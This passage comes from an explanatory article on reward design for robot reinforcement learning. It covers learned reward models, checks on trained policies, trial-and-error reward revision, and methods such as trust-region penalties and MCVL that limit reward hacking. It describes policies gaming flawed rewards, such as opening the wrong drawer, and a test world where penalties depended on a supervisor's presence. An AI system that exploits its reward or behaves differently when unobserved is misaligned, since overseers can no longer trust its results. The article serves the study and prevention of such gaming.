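| Reward used in training | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
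| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person's judgement | 75% | 90% |

A person was still the best judge of success and could have judged the episodes quickly. Training lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 per episode, so there could have been as few as 86 episodes. A learned reward saves more work when there are many tasks, or thousands of episodes as in the drawer experiments.

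Lee and colleagues also found in simulation that more accurate reward models produced more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83. This is compatible with CriticHack, where success did rise. Average accuracy can help predict how much a policy will improve at its task without predicting what else the policy will learn.

In the same simulations, a learned progress score worked much better than a learned yes-or-no judgment of success, and nearly as well as the true reward. Partial credit therefore seems worthwhile when a model supplies the reward, even though it gives the policy more ways to earn reward without finishing the task.

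Liang and colleagues tested Robometer on a real arm with a pretrained policy. Their training method, DSRL, leaves the policy unchanged and learns which random noise to feed into it. With Robometer supplying the reward, success on a one-stage task rose from 20% to 85% in 45 minutes or less, compared with 55% with RoboReward. Each was tested in 20 trials, so the gap could be partly luck. The gap was larger on a two-stage task, 70% against 20%, because RoboReward often misjudged when the first stage was complete.

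Comparisons between videos made Robometer much more accurate. In new scenes, a version trained only to predict progress ranked attempts by quality with a Kendall correlation of .31, where 1 is a perfect order and 0 is no relation. Adding comparisons raised this to .54, and adding recordings of failures raised it to .64. Yet the same model could hardly tell one drawer from another, so learning from failures helps only with the kinds of failure in the data.

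In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained separate models to compare two moments, estimate progress and recognise completion. The average error in estimated progress fell modestly, from 0.38 to 0.30 on a scale of 0 to 1, and the share of exactly correct answers rose only from 13.1% to 13.9%. This may be partly because the labels assume that a robot halfway through a video has done half of the task. Even so, all three rewards improved on an imitation policy in simulation, and the progress score helped most. Using that score to give better moments more weight in imitation learning also improved performance on all four real-world tasks.

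#### Withholding reward when the match is poor

*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more cautious method. Its model finds the part of one successful demonstration that most closely matches the robot's last few frames. The robot earns a reward of 1 if the match is strong enough and lies further along the demonstration than any earlier confident match, and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose a robot folding a cloth has been confidently matched to a point 40% of the way through the demonstration. If its next movement weakly resembles a point at 70%, its recorded progress stays at 40%. The robot also can't earn the same reward twice by unfolding the cloth and folding it again, so the formula avoids the flaw in the bicycle's progress bonus. However, the reward depends on the number of advances and not on their size, so a robot that passes through every stage of the demonstration earns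 more than one that takes a shortcut.

Yang and colleagues compared how several models scored one successful and one failed attempt at folding cloth, with one point awarded for each new high in progress. With RARM, the failure earned half as much as the success. With four other models, including Robometer and Robo-Dopamine, it earned between 82% and 97% as much. Without RARM's confidence test, the failure earned almost twice as much as the success. This comparison covers only one pair of attempts, but RARM also achieved the best overall success across nine simulated tasks.

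On a real two-armed robot, policies trained with RARM succeeded more often than policies trained with a sparse reward for success. After 30 training attempts, the RARM policies opened a drawer in 19 of 30 tests, compared with 16 for the sparse-reward policies. They picked up an eraser in 17 tests, compared with 9, and passed an object between the arms in 14, compared with 5.

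## Checking the trained policy and revising the reward

A rising reward curve shows only that the robot has learned to earn more reward. To find out whether a trained policy does the task, an engineer can:

1. score it on a measure that the reward did not use;
2. count its outcomes by type;
3. compare it with a policy trained on the plain success signal;
4. change the scene so that known shortcuts stop working;
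5. watch a random sample of episodes;
6. repeat the tests on the physical robot.

If the policy fails, designers usually edit the reward and train again, which often introduces new mistakes. Some newer algorithms are instead designed to limit gaming during training.

### A measure outside the reward

If the reward is based on a brick's height, the engineer could also measure the brick's final distance from its target. If the training reward keeps rising while that distance stops shrinking or grows, that is a warning sign. The same kind of check would expose the bicycle that rode in circles, because it never reached its destination.

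The check misses any fault that the two measures share. If both use the block's position in room coordinates, an arm that moves the table will score well on both. The check would also have missed the wrong-drawer problem in the CriticHack experiments, where the success rate rose along with the reward.

### Counting outcomes by type

Side effects need to be counted separately from task success. If each attempt gets only one label (success, wrong-object failure or other failure), the labels identify attempts that open only the wrong drawer, but an attempt that opens both drawers counts as a success. Luo and colleagues therefore also counted every attempt that opened the upper drawer more than 20 mm further, whatever else happened. Training on the learned reward model Robometer raised the rate of these attempts by 15.7 percentage points, while the rate of wrong-object failures rose by 10.9 points.

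It also helps to run the policy from the same starting conditions before and after training. In five runs from a second starting policy, training taught the robot to open drawers, but often the wrong one. Of the attempts that had previously failed in other ways, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures.

A count by type can't include a failure that nobody thought to define.

### How many trials the comparison needs

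In the CriticHack trials on a physical Franka arm, two sets of policies had almost the same success rate. Each column below pools 120 trials, 40 for each of three policies. The repaired score came from images in which a program had put the other drawers back.

| Outcome | Trained on Robometer's score | Trained on the repaired score |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 21 | 22 |
| Wrong drawer | 29 | 13 |
| Other failure | 70 | 85 |

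For two rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, a standard formula for the number of trials per policy is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For wrong-drawer rates of 24.2% and 10.8%, n is about 125 trials per policy, so testing both policies takes about two hours at 30 seconds per trial. Distinguishing success rates of 17.5% and 18.3% would take more than 30,000 trials per policy. With 20 trials per policy, the engineer would expect about five wrong-drawer trials for one policy and two for the other, and would have roughly a one-in-five chance of a statistically significant result.

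The repaired policies also ran after the others, so a change in the lighting or the arm could explain part of the gap. The control policies, which alternated with the Robometer policies, opened the wrong drawer in 12 of 120 trials, so timing is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 trials per policy. Even a policy that succeeds in 20 out of 20 trials could have a true success rate as low as 83%. These numbers assume independent trials, but trials that share a setup or an operator may not be independent.

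Testing both policies from the same starting positions lets the engineer compare them pair by pair, which can reduce the number of trials needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of work on robot hands, gives 57 matched pairs as the number needed to detect a 20-point gap in success rate, whereas unpaired trials would take about 97 per policy to distinguish rates of 40% and 60%. The reduction depends on how often one policy succeeds and the other fails from the same start. The review also describes a difference that took 80 trials to establish with pass-or-fail scores but 18 with a continuous score. A continuous score for the middle drawer would still not measure performance on the upper one.

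Ordinary confidence intervals are invalid if an engineer stops testing as soon as the results look good. Sequential tests account for early stopping. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents one for success rates, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to other measures.

A team at the Toyota Research Institute uses 50 trials per task and condition on hardware and 200 in simulation, with evaluators who don't know which policy is running. Those trial counts are a sensible default for measuring success rates, but 50 trials per policy would have detected the difference in wrong-drawer errors less than half the time.

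### A control trained on plain success

If a trained policy often fails in a particular way, the reward may be the cause, but the starting policy may already have failed that way, or the training algorithm may make the failure more likely. To find out whether the reward is the cause, the engineer can train a second policy from the same starting policy, with the same algorithm and number of episodes but a different reward, and compare how often the two policies fail that way.

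Results vary from run to run, so comparing two rewards requires several runs with each. Luo and colleagues first trained five policies on Robometer's score and five on the simulator's measure of task completion. The difference in wrong-object failures had a p-value of 0.008, because only two of the 252 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five could have produced a gap that large.

The control can't reveal a fault in the success signal, because both policies will learn to exploit it. The control also fails if the success signal is too sparse to learn from, which is often why the engineer chose another reward. In that case, a control that starts from demonstrations or from easier positions may still work.

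### Changing the scene

Swapping two cubes shows whether a robot chooses by colour or by position, and bolting down a table stops a robot from earning reward by pushing it. It is harder to find shortcuts that nobody has noticed.

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) proposes searching for environments in which a proposed reward might lead to bad behaviour, so that the designer can correct the reward. In one case, a simulated self-driving car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles. A simple difficulty rating had marked some of the most useful test scenes as easy, so testing only on scenes rated hard would have missed them.

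A policy that fails in a changed scene may have learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. The engineer can check by scoring the failed episodes with the training reward. If they score highly, the reward is misspecified. If they score badly and the robot is otherwise competent, goal misgeneralisation is more likely. Changing the scene won't expose a shortcut that works in every scene, such as pressing too hard on every object.

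### Watching episodes

A random sample of episodes can reveal failures that nobody defined in advance, which a highlights reel usually won't show. A behaviour that occurs in 5% of episodes has a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 20 random episodes and a 95% chance in 60.

In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two raters gave high marks for completion to 75 clips of trained policies. They rated 11 of those clips as very unnatural, meaning the robot did the task in a way they hadn't expected. Watching the clips also revealed incorrect task descriptions and camera angles that hid the outcome.

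A vision-language model can rate many more episodes than people can, but the one in that study was least reliable on high-scoring policies. Its ratings of those policies differed from the benchmark by an average of about 0.42 on a scale of 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. Neither people nor models can reliably estimate force from video, so the engineer has to measure it.

### Testing on the physical robot

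Hardware tests can reveal that a policy depends on an error in the simulator's physics or on information that a real camera doesn't provide. They can also show whether a failure found in simulation matters in practice, as the wrong-drawer failure did.

But a real robot may fail for reasons unrelated to gaming. In the drawer experiments, the starting policy succeeded less often on the real arm than in simulation, before any learned reward had affected it. The starting policy and the control therefore need hardware trials too. A few dozen trials per policy will often miss rare failures.

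### Revising rewards by trial and error

After a failed check, most engineers adjust the reward, train again and look at the result. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) asked researchers how they had designed the rewards in their driving papers. Researchers from eight papers replied, and all had used trial and error.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested the consequences in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, when it isn't hungry. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

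#### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

In one experiment, researchers trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by the agents' true scores. They then ranked the functions again after changing the discount factor or the learning rate. The Kendall correlation between rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.04 to 0.12. With one reward function, the agent spent about 94,000 steps of a training run without hunger when the discount factor was 0.8, but only about 13,000 when it was 0.99.

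Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. For 107 rewards and four algorithms, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. The most extreme reward scored 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another. When the researchers repeated that comparison with 30 runs per algorithm, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The difference was still large, but the first gap was partly luck, as expected when picking the most extreme case.

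A reward that an engineer has tuned for one algorithm may make that algorithm look better than others. Booth and colleagues recommend using one fixed reward to measure success and another that the engineer can adjust to help the algorithm learn. In robotics, a sparse success test can serve as the fixed reward.

#### What experienced people did

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, an hour to train the best agent they could. All the available algorithms could learn from the plain reward, but 97% of participants shaped it.

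In 53% of cases, the best policy under the submitted reward failed to do the task properly in at least one layout. Of the 30 rewards, 25 worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 worked when they were in opposite corners.

One participant's reward gave 0.5 per step for being hungry but not thirsty, and 1 for being neither. On the smaller grid, the walk from water to food took 3 steps in the easy layout, which left a 73% chance of arriving without becoming thirsty. In the hard layout, the walk took 9 steps and the chance fell to 39%. The best policy under this reward in the hard layout was to stay hungry and avoid thirst, which tests on the easy layout alone would not have revealed.

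Most participants (83%) chose their reward values by asking how good each state was, and many overlooked that the agent adds up rewards over time. Rewarding a robot for every step that it holds a brick has the same flaw.

Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted it. Booth and colleagues counted a reward as overfitted if one of the participant's earlier rewards did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. The threshold was only 4 extra steps without hunger per 200-step episode, so some of the losses were modest, but others were severe. One participant replaced a reward that scored 138,092 with one that scored 1,031.

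The study used a single toy task, and an hour is less time than most engineers would spend. But rewards for a real robot usually have more terms, so there are more ways to make such mistakes.

The journal version of the driving study, by Knox, Allievi and Banzhaf (2023), offers eight sanity checks that don't depend on the learning algorithm. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) instead measures how closely a reward's ranking of behaviours matches a person's. This measure works only if the person's stated preferences are accurate.

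#### Letting a program revise the reward

Handing revision to a language model makes it faster, but *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found that many refinements to the process bring little benefit. The researchers tested 30 design choices, and only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of each policy that scored highest on its own reward during training;
- summarising the feedback to the language model;
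- ranking rewards by task success;
- showing the model four turns of its earlier work.

They also compared one batch of 16 candidate rewards with several smaller rounds of revision. The choice made little difference on seven of ten manipulation tasks. Revision helped on the other three, where a single batch did worst: opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking and placing an object.

The researchers tried only 24 combinations of design choices and built two methods that outranked all the published ones they tested. Neither method consistently produced policies that were both successful and natural on the humanoid tasks or the tasks with patients.

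If an engineer or a program keeps revising the reward until the policy passes every check, the checks become part of what the process optimises. It is therefore worth reserving some scenes and measures for testing the final policy.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Another way to limit gaming is to penalise the policy for moving away from one whose behaviour people already accept. The penalty usually compares the two policies' actions in each state. *Correlated Proxies* argues for comparing how often the policies visit each state, or each state-action pair, because small differences in action can add up.

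For example, a trusted policy might move a gripper 1 mm left or right at random with equal odds. A new policy that moves left 55% of the time differs little at any single step. But after 1,000 steps it will have drifted an average of 10 cm to the left, more than three times the distance the trusted policy would typically move from its starting point.

The paper proves a guarantee for the penalty on visits. It assumes that the proxy, the reward used in training, has a correlation of r with the true reward under the trusted policy. With both gains measured in standard deviations under that policy,

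true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

The χ² divergence measures how much the new policy's distribution of visits to state-action pairs differs from the trusted policy's. For each pair, the new policy's share of visits is squared and divided by the trusted policy's share. The divergence is the sum of these values over all pairs, minus 1.

If a trusted policy spends 1% of its steps holding a plug above a socket and the new one spends 20%, with the remaining steps split among other behaviors in the same proportions, χ² is about 3.6. At r = 0.8, the proxy then has to rise by more than 1.15 standard deviations before the formula guarantees any true improvement. If the new policy spends only 2% of its steps there, the threshold is about 0.06 standard deviations.

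The researchers tested both kinds of penalty on three of the problems Pan and colleagues had used to study faulty rewards. The table shows the true reward, where higher is better.

| Training | Glucose control (thousands) | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −72.6 | −2.28 | −12.26 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −599.0 | −57.38 | −29.57 |
| Proxy, penalty on actions | −74.8 | −1.29 | −12.29 |
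| Proxy, penalty on visited states and actions | −47.6 | −1.15 | −11.17 |
| True reward | −43.4 | −0.93 | −2.65 |

In the glucose problem, a policy could give slightly less insulin than the trusted policy at each step. Each difference looked harmless, but together they took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The penalty on visits prevented most of this damage.

The results somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because the researchers chose the best penalty strength for each method using the true reward, which an engineer usually doesn't have. The formula gives a suggested strength, but it depends on r, which is also unknown. Estimating how far the visits have shifted requires an extra network. None of the tests involved a robot arm.

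In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train the policy against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation r with the proxy. Their penalty, relative to the proxy reward, is proportional to √(1 − r²)/r. This factor is 0.48 at r = 0.9 and 3.2 at r = 0.3. The method had better worst-case results than the earlier method in five environments, but it also needs a value for r.

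Both guarantees require the new policy to avoid anything the trusted policy never does, which is a serious limitation for a robot that must learn to stack bricks and has never done so.

Keeping a new policy close to a trusted one also preserves the trusted policy's faults. The starting policy in the drawer experiments already opened the wrong drawer sometimes, so it could come to do so more often without changing much. Luo and colleagues found that the Robometer policies ended up about as far from the starting policy as those trained on rewards that did not increase wrong-object failures.

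### Screening new experience

*Modification-considering value learning* (MCVL), published in June 2026, requires no trusted policy. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, add a filter to an off-policy algorithm that decides which transitions may enter the replay buffer. The agent first learns to predict rewards from a set of transitions that contain no gaming. After that, whenever a reward differs noticeably from the prediction, the program:

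1. makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of updates, one with the new transition and one without it;
2. runs both copies from the same starting states;
3. scores both with the agent's current reward model and Q-function;
4. keeps the transition if the copy trained on it scores at least as well, and otherwise discards it and resets the environment.

The filter therefore accepts or rejects a surprising reward based on the behaviour it would lead to. If the scores are always within ε of the true return, the filter will reject any transition that would lower the true return by more than 2ε, but in practice nobody knows ε.

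#### The arm-reaching test

In one test by Opryshko and colleagues, a simulated arm had to bring its tip to a random target. The reward was the negative of the distance to the target, minus a penalty for effort. They planted a one-time bonus of 50 points for keeping the tip inside a small fixed region for 15 steps in a row, as if the arm were holding down a hidden button.

Random movements almost never triggered the bonus. An ordinary algorithm, TD3, found it when a target happened to fall inside the region, and then learned to neglect the real targets and pursue the bonus. The filter rejected those transitions, and the arm did about as well as one trained on the true reward. The filter lengthened training from 75 minutes to 135, and on two simulated walking robots it made training 3.0 and 4.2 times as long.

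The researchers also tested a simpler method. They trained the reward model on the early random movements, froze it and used its predictions in place of the real rewards, without filtering anything. This matched training on the true reward in five of seven environments, including the arm task. The frozen model failed badly in a grid world where a penalty depended on whether a supervisor was present, while MCVL still worked. An engineer could reasonably try the frozen model first.

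#### What a clean start assumes

In the arm test, random movements provided clean data because the bonus was hard to find. In the grid worlds, random exploration found the exploits quickly, so the researchers had to build safe versions of those worlds without the exploits. An engineer can do that only if they already know what the exploit is. In nearly all the tests, the researchers also used the environment to score the two copies. A physical robot would need a learned model of how its actions affect the scene, and the researchers tested such a model only in one simple grid world.

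The filter can't correct a reward that is wrong from the start. In Opryshko and colleagues' boat race example, if the reward model has learned that hitting the same blocks again earns points, the filter will accept policies that circle around them. The same would probably happen with a reward for holding a brick, or with Robometer's high scores for the wrong drawer, because the starting policy's attempts already contain those mistakes.
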